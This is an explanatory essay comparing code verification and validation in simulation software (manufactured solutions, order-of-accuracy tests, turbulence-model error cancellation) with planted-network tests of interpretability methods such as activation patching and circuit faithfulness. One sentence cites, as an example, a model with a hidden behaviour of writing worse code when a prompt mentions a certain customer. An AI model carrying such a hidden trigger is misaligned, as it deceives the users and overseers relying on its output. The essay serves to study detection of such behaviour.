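# Planted-solution tests in scientific computing and the validation of interpretability methods

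## What do verification and validation mean, and what do interpretability methods claim?

A planted-solution test checks a method on a problem whose answer the tester built in beforehand. Engineers who write simulation programs have used such tests for decades to find mistakes in their code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a neural network runs by examining its internal parts. More recently, they have begun to run similar tests, in which they build a network around a known algorithm and see whether their tools find it. In both fields, the tester can score the method against a right answer, which is otherwise hard to get. But the score measures how well the method does on the planted problem, and the people who rely on the method usually care about a different one.

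Engineers have the older vocabulary for what such a test establishes, and a metal bar is enough to explain it.

### Three questions about a heated bar

Take a bar that is hot in the middle and whose ends sit in melting ice. The temperature T at position x and time t follows the heat equation, ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x², where α is a constant that depends on the metal. A computer cannot work with the continuous equation directly. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, uses this same equation to show what a program does instead. It cuts the bar into cells of width Δx and time into steps of length Δt, and at every step it updates each point from its own temperature and those of its two neighbours:

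T(new) = T + (αΔt/Δx²) × (T(left) − 2T + T(right))

The arithmetic approximates the equation, and the approximation improves as Δx and Δt shrink.

Suppose the temperature along the bar starts as half a sine wave with a peak of 100 degrees. An exact formula exists for this simple start, and it gives 37.27 degrees in the middle of the bar when αt/L² = 0.1, where L is the bar's length. A program with ten cells and twenty time steps gives 36.65 degrees. An engineer might have three separate worries about the program's result.

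Code verification looks for programming mistakes by checking that a program solves its stated equations correctly, whether or not those equations describe the world. In this example, the engineer can refine the grid and watch the error. With twenty cells and eighty steps, the program gives 37.12 degrees, and the error falls from 0.62 to 0.15 degrees, about a quarter of its earlier value, as theory predicts for this scheme. If the programmer had entered half the correct value of α, the results would have settled near 61 degrees however fine the grid. Most equations of practical interest have no exact formula to compare with, so engineers invent "manufactured" solutions.

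The program may also be correct but the grid too coarse. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular computation, normally one whose exact answer is unknown. Without the formula, the engineer would have only the results of the two runs, 36.65 and 37.12. If the error falls fourfold from the first run to the finer one, the finer run must still be off by about a third of the gap between them, or about 0.15 degrees. This estimate applies only to the temperature in the middle. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) says that solution verification is useful only for specified quantities of interest, since the same run may be accurate for one quantity and poor for another.

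The equation may still not describe the bar. A real bar loses some heat through its sides, and α may change with temperature. Validation checks how well a model agrees with the real system for a stated use, and it requires measurements. *Formulation of the thermal problem*, by Dowding, Pilch and Hills, sets up a validation exercise for a similar problem, one-dimensional heat conduction in a slab. It supplies data from a series of experiments for others to use in assessing the model and then predicting whether the system will meet a regulatory requirement.

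*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) gives the standard definitions, which it takes from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Verification means determining that an implementation "accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model" and the solution to that model. Validation means finding out how accurately a model represents the real world, judged by what people intend to use it for. The institute copied its definition of validation from the US Department of Defense. It extended the Department's definition of verification with the clause about the solution, because its members cared most about numerical accuracy.

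That definition of verification covers both the program and a single run of it. Oberkampf and Trucano assign programming mistakes to code verification, and errors from the grid, the time step, unfinished iteration and rounding to solution verification. Neither kind compares results with the physical world. In *Code verification*, part of a textbook on the subject, Roy (2010) tells readers that six chapters contain no experimental data.

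The order of the three checks matters. Roy puts code verification before solution verification because an error estimate means little if the program is faulty. The program with the mistyped α would do well on the comparison of grids, and the engineer would report a small numerical error for an answer that is wrong by more than 20 degrees. Both checks come before validation because, as Oberkampf and Trucano warn, errors can cancel. Suppose the real bar loses a little heat through its sides, which the equation leaves out, and a thermometer reads 36.7 degrees. The equation's exact answer is 37.27, but the ten-cell run gives 36.65 because the coarse grid's error nearly cancels the error from the missing heat loss, so refining the grid would make the agreement worse.

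Neither verification nor validation proves that the next prediction will be right. Oberkampf and Trucano liken code verification to a legal case, in which evidence accumulates that the program has no mistakes. They also report the engineer Patrick Roache's rival view that it is more like proving a theorem and can be finished for a fixed version of a program. There is less room for optimism about validation. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, treat validation results as historical statements about the cases tested. Inferences from these results to new cases are strong where the physics is simple and commonly very weak where it is complex.

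### What a transformer computes

Interpretability researchers mostly study transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. While computing these scores, it maintains a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Interpretability researchers call these vectors the residual stream, largely following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

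Each layer of the network adds to the stream. Its attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the vector. If x is the stream before the heads h₁, h₂ and so on, the stream after them is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats every position separately, adds its own output. A head in a late layer therefore receives only the sum of what earlier parts added. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers have studied heavily despite its limited abilities, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

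Anyone with the network's weights can print all of these numbers, called activations, for any input. An interpretability method is supposed to produce a claim about what the activations do.

An interpretability method often returns a circuit, which is the part of the network's computation graph claimed to carry out a given task. The graph's nodes are typically heads and MLPs, and its edges are the flow of information between them. A method may instead return a set of features, which are variables that the network represents in its activations, such as "this name has occurred before". A feature need not correspond to a single number in the activations. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) summarise the most popular hypothesis, which is that most features are inactive most of the time and many of them overlap in a smaller space. This arrangement is called superposition.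 To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Gupta and colleagues caution that an SAE's features can be readable and reconstruct most of the residual stream without being the variables that the network uses.

A method can also describe a hidden behaviour, such as a model writing worse code whenever a prompt mentions a certain customer. This is a claim about what the model does, so someone who guessed the right prompt could check it by looking at the model's outputs. A claim about a circuit or a feature is about how the model does it, and cannot be checked from outputs alone.

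### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads mark the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

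The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small sometimes fails at it. The model's accuracy in that paper was 79.7%, which is probably lower because the right name had to score higher than every other token, not only the other name.

Activation patching tests whether a particular head matters. The researcher runs the model on the sentence above and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on a second sentence that differs in one respect, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the answer is "John", but replaces the head's output with the saved one and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If this raises the probability of "Mary" relative to "John", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

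Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising. The reverse, noising, puts an activation from the altered sentence into the original run, and they stress that it is a different experiment. Denoising shows which activations are enough to restore a behaviour, while noising shows which ones the behaviour needs. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, and a researcher may conclude that it is idle, whereas denoising either one restores the answer. The choice of altered sentence also limits what a patch can show. Both sentences above call for a name, so this experiment will miss a head that only detects that a name should come next.

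Ablation is a blunter method in which the researcher removes a component's contribution and checks whether the model performs worse. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but this gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the output's usual level. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name occurs twice while keeping the information about grammar.

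If a researcher ablates everything outside a proposed circuit, what remains is a test of the circuit. Its faithfulness is how far it alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour on the task. The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full logit difference of 3.56, or 87% of it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

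Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the whole network.

### The missing answer key

A faithful circuit can still be incorrect or incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit that left out the backups was about as faithful as the full one. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the full circuit and the model diverge, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, most of the original effect. The 26-head circuit is therefore incomplete, but we can't tell how much is missing because there is no correct circuit to compare it with.

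Gupta and colleagues point out that a procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it tells true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits in the models of interest. They therefore built 86 small transformers with known circuits, training most of them to follow algorithms compiled from short programs. Mueller and colleagues also built a model with a known circuit, for the indirect-object task. They could not say what the best attainable faithfulness score would be on ordinary models, but on this one they could score each method on whether it picked out the true edges.

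Verification and validation are engineering terms, but the comparison with interpretability holds up to a point. A planted network is one into which somebody deliberately put a known algorithm, feature set or behaviour. Running a circuit finder on it resembles code verification, because the tester knows the answer and checks whether the tool returns it. Validation is harder to match. An engineer who has verified a program that predicts a bar's temperature can check its predictions with a thermometer. A researcher whose method has passed on planted networks next applies it to a network shaped by ordinary training, where nobody specified the algorithm and there is no independent measurement of it to compare with. Does success on planted networks give any reason to trust the method on trained ones, and if so, for which methods and which kinds of claim?

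## How does a manufactured solution test a simulation code?

Exact formulas like the one for the heated bar are rare, and those that exist for fluid flow or radiation usually describe problems so simple that they leave much of the program untested. With the method of manufactured solutions, the tester instead chooses a function, changes the equations so that the function solves them exactly, and then checks whether the program finds it.

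Roache and Steinberg published the first systematic account of the method in 1984. They had used algebra software to write about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran for a three-dimensional problem, too much to check by reading. Pautz's *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2001) cites work on radiation transport from the 1970s that already used parts of the idea. According to Roy, Oberkampf and Blottner later gave the method its name. Acceptance was slow, and even senior researchers misunderstood the method, but it is now routine. PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a manual page for a program that simulates the Earth's crust, describes such tests of four features. MOOSE's *Method of Manufactured Solutions (MMS)* documents the tools for building these tests that come with Idaho National Laboratory's simulation framework.

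### Choosing the answer first

Roache's standard example uses Burgers' equation, a simple stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + α ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the fluid's speed at position x and time t. The first term on the right is advection, which means that the fluid carries its own speed along with it. The second is diffusion, which smooths out differences as it did in the bar. Roache picks a sine wave that travels at speed C on top of a constant A:

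U = A + sin(x − Ct)

This wave does not solve Burgers' equation. To find out how far it misses, write B for x − Ct and differentiate: ∂U/∂t = −C cos B, ∂U/∂x = cos B, and ∂²U/∂x² = −sin B. Moving every term of the equation to the left and putting these in leaves a remainder, Q:

Q = ∂U/∂t + U ∂U/∂x − α ∂²U/∂x² = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B

The tester now adds Q to the right-hand side as a source term:

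∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + α ∂²u/∂x² + Q

If we put U into this modified equation, the advection and diffusion terms cancel the last two parts of Q. This leaves −C cos B on the right, which equals ∂U/∂t. So U solves the modified equation, and we didn't have to solve the equation to find it.

For example, suppose A = 2 and C = 1. At a point where B = 0, U is 2, its slope is 1 and its curvature is 0. Burgers' equation alone would make the speed fall at a rate of 2 there, but the chosen wave falls at a rate of 1. Q makes up the difference, so it equals 1 at that point. It acts like a force that keeps the fluid on the chosen wave.

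The tester gives the program the source term Q, the starting values and the boundary conditions, but withholds the invented solution U to compare with the program's output. The boundary conditions also come from U. If the domain runs from x = 0 to x = 1, the tester can prescribe either the speed at the right-hand end, A + sin(1 − Ct), or its slope there, cos(1 − Ct). Both lead to the same U, so one invented solution can test separate pieces of boundary code. It can also test a program for a different equation, since only Q has to change. For a real flow code, Q runs to many lines, so testers use algebra software to derive it and write it as code.

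### Measuring how fast the error shrinks

Even a faultless program will not return U exactly, because it works on a grid. The tester has to tell this ordinary error apart from the effect of a mistake. Roy ranks four ways of doing so, from weakest to strictest. An expert can judge whether the output looks right. The tester can measure the error and decide whether it is small enough, refine the grid and check that the error shrinks, or check that it shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Roy recommends the last test because it is the hardest to pass and therefore the most sensitive to mistakes.

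The predicted rate comes from comparing the program's arithmetic with the equation it replaces. In the heated bar, the program used (T(left) − 2T + T(right))/Δx² in place of the second derivative ∂²T/∂x². A Taylor expansion shows that this expression equals the true second derivative plus (Δx²/12) ∂⁴T/∂x⁴ and smaller terms. Engineers call this difference the truncation error. Halving Δx cuts this part of the error to a quarter, while the part from the time step shrinks only in proportion to Δt. The bar's second run therefore used twice as many cells but four times as many time steps, so that both parts fell fourfold.

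In general, once the grid is fine enough, the error follows

E ≈ K hᵖ

where h is the grid spacing, K is a constant that depends on the problem, and p is the order of accuracy. Theory supplies the formal order. The observed order comes from running the program on two grids and comparing the errors:

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r

where r is the ratio of the two spacings, so r = 2 if the tester halves the grid. The table gives an invented example, in which a second-order program runs on three grids, first without a mistake and then with one at the boundary.

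| Grid spacing | Error without the mistake | Error with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.0160 | 0.0180 |
| h/2 | 0.0040 | 0.0088 |
| h/4 | 0.0010 | 0.0043 |

In the middle column, each error is a quarter of the one above it, so p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. In the right-hand column, the errors only halve, and p is about 1.03. Someone who ran only the coarsest grid would see an error of 0.0180 instead of 0.0160 and would have no reason to worry, because the mistake shows up in how fast the error shrinks as the grid is refined. Roache finds that analysts new to the method expect it to miss subtle mistakes, and that those who still object later usually find it too sensitive. A cruder formula at a single boundary point may hardly change the error, yet it can reduce the whole solution to first-order accuracy.

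The formula for p is reliable only when nothing else disturbs the error. Large time steps can distort the result even when the method is correct. Suppose a program solves du/dt = −u, starting from u = 1, with a correct first-order method. Halving the time step from 0.5 to 0.25 gives p of about 1.2 if the run stops at t = 1, but only about 0.3 if it stops at t = 10. With smaller steps, both values move towards 1. Rounding can also distort p when the error is very small. *OpenSBLI* (2016) reports tests of automatically generated code with schemes of even order from 2 to 12. The twelfth-order results departed from the expected order, probably because the error had reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic precision. Roy's rule is to keep rounding error, and the error from stopping an iterative solver early, at least 100 times smaller than the error under study.

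A person has to decide what counts as a pass. In *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, Wu and Mitchell ask whether a fourth-order program is correct if its measured order is 3.95, or 3.89. They tried to avoid setting a threshold by making small, random-looking changes to a program and checking whether its accuracy got worse. They reasoned that a correct high-order method depends on precisely chosen constants, so small changes should easily reduce its accuracy. Most altered versions did get worse, but a few improved, and some programs with bugs lost accuracy more easily than the correct ones, so Wu and Mitchell could not say how to automate the check.

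The order test is imprecise, but engineers who use it know from theory, before the test begins, how the error should behave. Interpretability researchers lack such a prediction. (The engineers do not draw this comparison themselves.) Someone who runs a circuit finder on a planted network can count how many of the true edges it returned, but has no theory to predict how many a correctly working tool should return. The researcher therefore has to decide whether the score is good enough, which is the second-weakest of Roy's four criteria.

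### What the test catches

*Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Roy, Nelson and colleagues, 2004) applied the method to two working programs for air flow: Premo, written for the US nuclear stockpile programme, and Wind, maintained jointly by NASA, Boeing and an Air Force centre. In tests of flow without friction on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, the error in both programs fell by a factor of four each time the grid spacing was halved, as it should for a second-order method.

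They also found mistakes. In one case, switching off an optional feature also set to zero a term that the program needed for second-order accuracy. The program still converged to the right answer, but at first order. In another, somebody had accidentally turned on a rotating frame of reference, which added forces that did not belong in the problem and produced an error that refinement could not remove.

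Pautz tested Attila, a program that Los Alamos National Laboratory developed to calculate how radiation moves through matter. Some of the tests used solutions so simple that the program should have reproduced them exactly, apart from rounding. It didn't, and Pautz traced the failures to a division by zero and to mistakes in the routines that read the input and in the handling of certain boundary data.

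Stories like these show that the method finds real bugs, but not how many it misses. To measure that, someone has to know where all the bugs are, so Salari and Knupp ran a blind test, reported in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000). Salari had written and verified a program for compressible and incompressible flow. Knupp deliberately put mistakes into it, and Salari used manufactured solutions to look for them without knowing what Knupp had done.

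Of the 21 cases, one was a placebo in which Knupp had changed nothing. Ten contained mistakes that affected the accuracy of the solution, and Salari caught all ten. Some of the remaining cases involved something outside the solution, such as a wrong time step or a fault in the processing of results. Others contained what Salari and Knupp call formal mistakes, which are programming errors that don't change the order of accuracy. For example, a fault in an iterative solver may make it take more rounds to reach the same answer. Salari caught several of the less serious mistakes and missed several of the formal ones, as the theory of the method predicts.

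Catching all ten mistakes is impressive, but ten is a small sample. A method that caught only three in four such mistakes would still get a perfect score about one time in eighteen. Knupp also chose all the mistakes himself, so they reflect his sense of how programmers go wrong. Later work also supports the method, though. In *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020), Freno, Matula and Johnson planted four errors in a program for electromagnetic scattering. One error raised the weights in a numerical integral by 1%, which was enough to stop the program from converging on the right answer. Another let the program converge, but only at first order, and the slow rate revealed the error.

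### Reaching every part of the program

A manufactured solution can expose a mistake in a term of the equations only if that term is nonzero for the solution. Early claims about the accuracy of commercial flow codes were often based on textbook cases such as Poiseuille flow, in which pressure drives a fluid steadily along a pipe or channel. The speed varies across the channel but not along it, so the advection terms are zero everywhere, and a programmer could enter them with the wrong sign and still get the correct result. Couette flow, in which fluid moves between two plates as one slides past the other, tests even fewer terms. Its speed varies linearly from one plate to the other, so the diffusion term, which is a second derivative, is also zero, as Roy notes.

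An invented function can have the same weakness. Suppose U = F(t) + G(x) + H(y). However complicated F, G and H are, differentiating U by x and then by y gives zero, so the test does not exercise any term that contains ∂²u/∂x∂y. The tester can fix this by adding a function that depends jointly on x and y. For flow with friction, where such cross-derivatives occur, Roy and colleagues added sines and cosines of the product xy.

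Each term must be large enough for the test to reveal a mistake in it. If the correct parts of a program contribute an error of h² and a mistake in the friction terms adds 0.000001 × h, the mistake will dominate only when h is below one millionth. On any practical grid, the program will appear to be second order. To avoid this kind of false pass, Roy and colleagues set the viscosity of their gas to 10 N·s/m², several hundred thousand times that of air, which made friction about as important as advection.

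Testing all the equations does not test all the program's options, because each combination of grid type, boundary condition and numerical scheme may run different code. Roy and colleagues used only uniform grids and steady flows, and they list non-uniform grids and accuracy in time among the things they did not verify. Pautz could in principle have designed one complicated problem that exercised everything in Attila, but refining the grid in space, energy and angle at once would have made the computation too large. He instead used a series of smaller problems, which also made it easier to locate a fault. These tests did not cover electron transport or particles that gain energy when they scatter.

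Knupp and Ober (2008), in *A Code Verification Checklist*, propose a table with a row for each feature an application needs and a column for each test the program has passed. An empty row means that no test covers that feature. Each feature gets a grade from 0 to 3, based on how much of it the tests cover and how strict they are. Comparison with an exact solution on successively finer grids counts as a strong test, while an expert's impression of a plot counts as a weak one. The program as a whole gets the grade of its lowest-graded feature, however well the others are tested.

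### Why the solution need not be realistic

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2002), a paper by Roache with the same title as Salari and Knupp's report, states that benchmarks need a complex enough structure but do not have to be realistic, because code verification is purely a matter of mathematics. Pautz's reason is that the program solves the same equations in the same way whether the problem is real or artificial. No real gas has the viscosity that Roy and colleagues chose. Roache's other solution for Burgers' equation, U = sin(t)·eˣ, does not resemble a flow, but Roache considers it just as good as the sine wave.

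A realistic solution can even make a worse test. In a realistic flow along a surface, speeds change sharply with distance from the surface and slowly in the direction of the flow, so some derivatives are nearly zero and the test barely exercises them. Roache would like all the terms to be of roughly similar size, which is easier to arrange with an invented function. A realistic-looking solution also invites arguments about whether it is realistic enough, which have no bearing on whether the program is correct. Realism does matter for some other uses of manufactured solutions, such as tuning the formulas that estimate numerical error.

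The program must still be able to handle the solution. If the program takes the square root of the temperature to get the speed of sound, the invented temperature has to be positive. Testers also prefer smooth functions, because a jump in the solution lowers the order of accuracy even when the program is correct.

An invented problem can stand in for a real one because both run through the same instructions, but a smooth solution may not reach every branch of a program. Many flow codes use a limiter to prevent false oscillations near shock waves, for example, and Roy and colleagues did not use theirs. Roache concedes in an earlier paper that a program could pass a grid test and still contain a limit on some parameter that the test never reached. Testers can design more tests for those branches, and researchers have since manufactured solutions with shocks and other jumps. The invented problems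 therefore don't need to be realistic, provided that together they test the code that the real problem will use.

Like a simulation code, a circuit finder runs the same instructions on every input, and a planted network can show whether they contain a bug. But a planted network has to meet a harder condition than a manufactured solution, because researchers also want to know whether a bug-free circuit finder gives correct answers on trained networks. Roache's argument doesn't address that question.

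### Can the work be finished, and is it worth it?

Roache's view that verification can be finished, like a proof, depends on how thorough the test is. Once a program has shown the right order of accuracy on a problem that exercises every term, running it on simpler problems adds almost nothing, although it may help users learn the program. Testing with simple problems alone never ends, because each one leaves some part of the program untested and a sceptic can always ask for another. Roy and colleagues agree that verification needs doing only once for a given set of options, as long as nobody changes the code, but they add that no rigorous proof exists that a program is free of mistakes, and that one is unlikely to be found. People change research codes all the time, and some centres repeat their verification tests every day.

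Rider, an engineer with long experience of verifying simulation codes, has objected that the method makes a lot of work for programmers, because source terms are difficult to produce, easy to get wrong and need careful debugging. Roache agrees that it takes work but thinks most of the effort goes into learning to use algebra software, which a team can then use for many programs. A single thorough solution may also replace several simple ones. If a program has 100 combinations of options and each would otherwise need ten textbook problems, using one manufactured solution in place of the ten cuts the number of grid studies from 1,000 to 100.

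The evidence partly supports Rider. When Pautz first added source terms to Attila, evaluating them at single points in each cell changed the observed order. Attila's method requires a weighted average, and the correct order appeared only after Pautz used one. In another project, algebra software wrote the source terms in double precision but with single-precision constants, which spoiled the first round of tests. Faults like these usually make a correct program appear faulty, which wastes time but is less dangerous than passing a program that is actually faulty.

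A mismatch between the observed and formal order of accuracy can come from an error in the theory rather than the program. Pautz expected third-order accuracy throughout Attila but found it only for totals and averages over the whole problem, while errors measured cell by cell shrank at second order. The earlier analysis had considered only one dimension. A tester who finds a mismatch may therefore need a new mathematical analysis to determine whether the program is wrong.

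Rider also objects that describing verification as "just" mathematics gives managers an excuse to put it off and spend the money on comparisons with experiment. Roache answers that those comparisons then suffer as well. Suppose a team sets out to validate a model M but its program contains a mistake. The team is then comparing M plus the mistake with experiment, and if the combination happens to agree with the measurements, the team will publish M as validated. Another team that programs M correctly will get different results. Roache says that this has happened in fluid dynamics, where programs that supposedly contained the same model have disagreed, partly because of coding errors and partly because published descriptions left out details.

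### Mistakes that leave the order unchanged

The test cannot show whether a program is fast or will remain stable on a hard problem. It also misses errors from approximations unrelated to the grid. For example, a program that simulates a wing in open air has to put an outer boundary somewhere, and if the boundary is too close to the wing, the result will be wrong however fine the grid is. This error never appears in a manufactured problem, because the tester knows the exact values at the boundary wherever it lies.

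A more awkward gap is that the test can miss mistakes that do affect the answer. Suppose a first-order program should have an error of 0.4h, and a mistake adds another 0.3h. The total error, 0.7h, still halves when h does, so p is 1 and the program passes. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan demonstrated this in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* (2020) by putting a first-order mistake into a first-order method, which the ordinary test failed to find.

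They address this by predicting the size of the error as well as its rate. Because the tester knows U and all its derivatives, the tester can calculate the leading terms of the truncation error for a particular grid. *Rigorous Code Verification* (2019), a conference paper on the same technique, describes comparing this prediction with the actual difference between the program's output and the manufactured solution. In the example above, the tester would expect an error of 0.4h, find 0.7h and look for the cause. Testing a program for shallow-water flow, Krueger and colleagues detected every mistake that affected how it implemented its numerical scheme.

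A program with such a mistake still converges to the right answer, and an engineer who compares two grids, as in the bar example, will get a fair estimate of the larger error. The main drawback is that the program needs a finer grid than it should. Mistakes that lower the order or stop convergence are more serious, and the ordinary test is good at finding those.

A tester can find the truncation error with little computation by inserting the exact solution into the program's discrete equations and measuring what is left over. This doesn't require solving the equations. But *Code Verification for Practically Singular Equations* (2022) shows that for singular systems, which do not have a unique solution, this test cannot detect coding errors of certain orders. For these systems, solving the equations and measuring the error in the best available solution works better.

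## Where does physics fail to keep verification and validation apart?

Engineers readily acknowledge one way of mixing up the two checks. Roache warned that a team may validate its model plus an unknown coding error (M1 + E1) instead of the model alone (M1). Even careful teams can do this, because the comparison with experiment may still look fine. Validation often relies on a total, such as the heat that flows through a whole wall. A program that calculates too much heat flow through one half of the wall and too little through the other can still get the total right.

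In this case, code verification can find E1 and the programmer can remove it. Some turbulence simulations pose a harder problem, because the numerical error is part of the reason the answer is right.

### Codes that disagree about the same model

Turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and the smallest are usually too small for a practical grid to resolve. One workaround that needs relatively little computation is to solve the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe only the average flow, and use a turbulence model to represent the effect of all the eddies. Rumsey (2009), in *Consistency, Verification, and Validation of Turbulence Models for Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Applications*, reports that codes with ostensibly the same turbulence model often fail to approach the same result on increasingly fine grids.

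Some of the grids were too coarse, and some of the codes may have contained mistakes. Engineers also use different models under the same name, sometimes without realising it. Rumsey lists five variants of the popular Spalart–Allmaras model besides the standard one. Most codes leave out one feature of the model, and one variant exists because some programmers also drop a term that originally belonged with that feature.

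Rumsey then ran exactly the same version of the model in two codes, CFL3D and FUN3D, which use different kinds of grid. As the grids became finer, the codes approached the same results for flow over a flat plate, two streams mixing behind a thin plate, and flow over a bump in a channel. For the mixing streams, one of CFL3D's results oscillated from grid to grid, and a standard procedure would have put its numerical error above 4%. Comparison with FUN3D showed that the error was well below 0.5%.

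At an earlier workshop, Rumsey and Thomas had applied the same codes to a manufactured solution and then to an experiment (*Application of FUN3D and CFL3D to the Third Workshop*). Refining the grid should bring the codes closer to the exact manufactured solution, but faults in the turbulence model might keep them away from the experimental measurements however fine the grid. Verification and validation should be separate in this way, and they can be for RANS because the grid spacing does not appear in the equations. The turbulence model therefore implies a fixed solution, which the program approaches as the grid is refined, whether or not that solution is right.

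### A model that changes with the grid

Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the large eddies directly and models only the small ones. To separate them, engineers average the velocity over a small region of width Δ, an operation they call filtering. The averaging leaves a gap in the equations, because the average of a square is not the square of the average. If half the fluid in a region moves at speed 1 and half at speed 3, the average speed is 2, and its square is 4. The average of the squares is 5. Advection depends on products of velocities, so the filtered equations need the 5, but a simulation that stores only the average speed cannot supply it. In one dimension, the missing quantity is

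τ = average(u²) − (average u)²

which equals 1 here. A subgrid model, or closure, estimates τ from the filtered flow. Smagorinsky's classic version treats the small eddies as extra viscosity:

extra viscosity = ℓ² |S|, with ℓ = CΔ

Here |S| measures how fast the filtered flow deforms, C is a constant that engineers tune, and ℓ is the Smagorinsky length.

In realistic applications, Δ is usually one or two times the grid spacing h, because a finer grid would take too much computation. An engineer who halves h therefore normally halves Δ too, which cuts ℓ² to a quarter, so the second run solves a different equation from the first. The error estimate for the heated bar no longer applies, because it is valid only when both runs approach the same answer. If the engineer keeps refining the grid, the subgrid model's contribution shrinks toward zero and the program eventually simulates every eddy,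 which requires the computation that LES was meant to avoid.

The engineer could instead hold Δ fixed and refine only h. The equations would then have a definite solution to approach. Geurts (2006), in *Interacting errors in large-eddy simulation*, works out how fine the grid would have to be. A standard second-order formula for the slope of a function f is

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

This is exactly the slope that f would have after averaging over the interval from x − h to x + h. So the program's arithmetic acts as a filter of width 2h, which is wider than the engineer's filter if Δ = h. The formula gives a slope 10% too low for a wave that spans eight cells, and 36% too low for one that spans four.

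Geurts compares the effect of this numerical filter with that of τ. When Δ = h, the numerical effect is larger over a wide range of eddy sizes. When Δ = 2h, the two are about equal or the numerical effect is smaller. The engineer can safely neglect it only at Δ = 4h. Doubling Δ/h at fixed Δ takes about 16 times as much computation, because the simulation needs twice as many cells in each of three directions and twice as many time steps. Going from Δ = h to Δ = 4h would therefore take about 256 times as much computation, and Geurts considers this requirement "quite unattainable" in practical applications.

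### When a finer grid gives a worse answer

Meyers, Geurts and Baelmans (2003), in *Database-analysis of errors in Large-Eddy Simulation*, studied a flow simple enough to measure both kinds of error, turbulence that dies away in a box. Their reference was a simulation of all the eddies on up to 384³ cells, which they compared with many large-eddy simulations on coarser grids. The error in the kinetic energy E splits into two parts:

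total error = [E(reference) − E(model, very fine grid)] + [E(model, very fine grid) − E(model, actual grid)]

The first bracket is the modelling error and the second is the numerical error. They can have opposite signs, as in the heated bar, where the coarse grid's error nearly cancelled the error from leaving out heat loss.

The turbulence simulations behaved in the same way. With ℓ held constant, Geurts reports, the total error was larger on 64³ cells than on 32³, even though the numerical error had become smaller. Geurts also ran the same kind of flow with different subgrid models and found these errors in the energy:

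| Subgrid model | 32³ cells | 48³ cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 5.2% |
| Dynamic | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Smagorinsky, with ℓ tuned | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The dynamic model calculates ℓ from the flow during the run. On the finer grid, it did worse than no subgrid model. For the last row, Geurts adjusted ℓ over several runs to bring the energy close to the reference. The best value found was 0.0042 times the width of the box on the coarse grid but 0.0020 on the finer one. The dynamic model's value on the finer grid was 0.0041, almost the best value for the coarse grid, yet its error was 7.0% instead of 1.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two runs set ℓ in different ways, but it suggests that the tuned value suited the coarse grid's numerical error as well as the turbulence.

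Tuning on the coarse grid took only a few runs that needed little computation, so someone who cared only about the energy would have good reason to do it. But Geurts tuned against the correct energy, which an engineer with a new flow doesn't have.

Later studies also found that numerical and modelling errors interact. Bae and Lozano-Durán (2022), in *Numerical and modeling error assessment of large-eddy simulation*, replaced the subgrid model with the correct term, taken from a simulation of all the eddies, so any remaining error had to be numerical. The numerical errors were about as large as typical modelling errors and often cancelled them. *Wall-modeled large-eddy simulation of turbulent smooth body separation* (2024) compared schemes that damp the flow by different amounts. Little damping worked best where the flow stayed attached to a surface, and more damping worked best where it separated.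 When an engineer picks a scheme because it agrees with experiment, the scheme's damping therefore acts as part of the turbulence model.

The errors do not always cancel. In *Reynolds number dependence of length scales governing turbulent flow separation* (2024), another study of separating flow, accurate surface pressures required the finest of the regular grids. For one case, an extra run on a grid twice as fine in each direction confirmed that the results had converged. So an engineer can sometimes show that an LES result does not depend on a lucky choice of grid.

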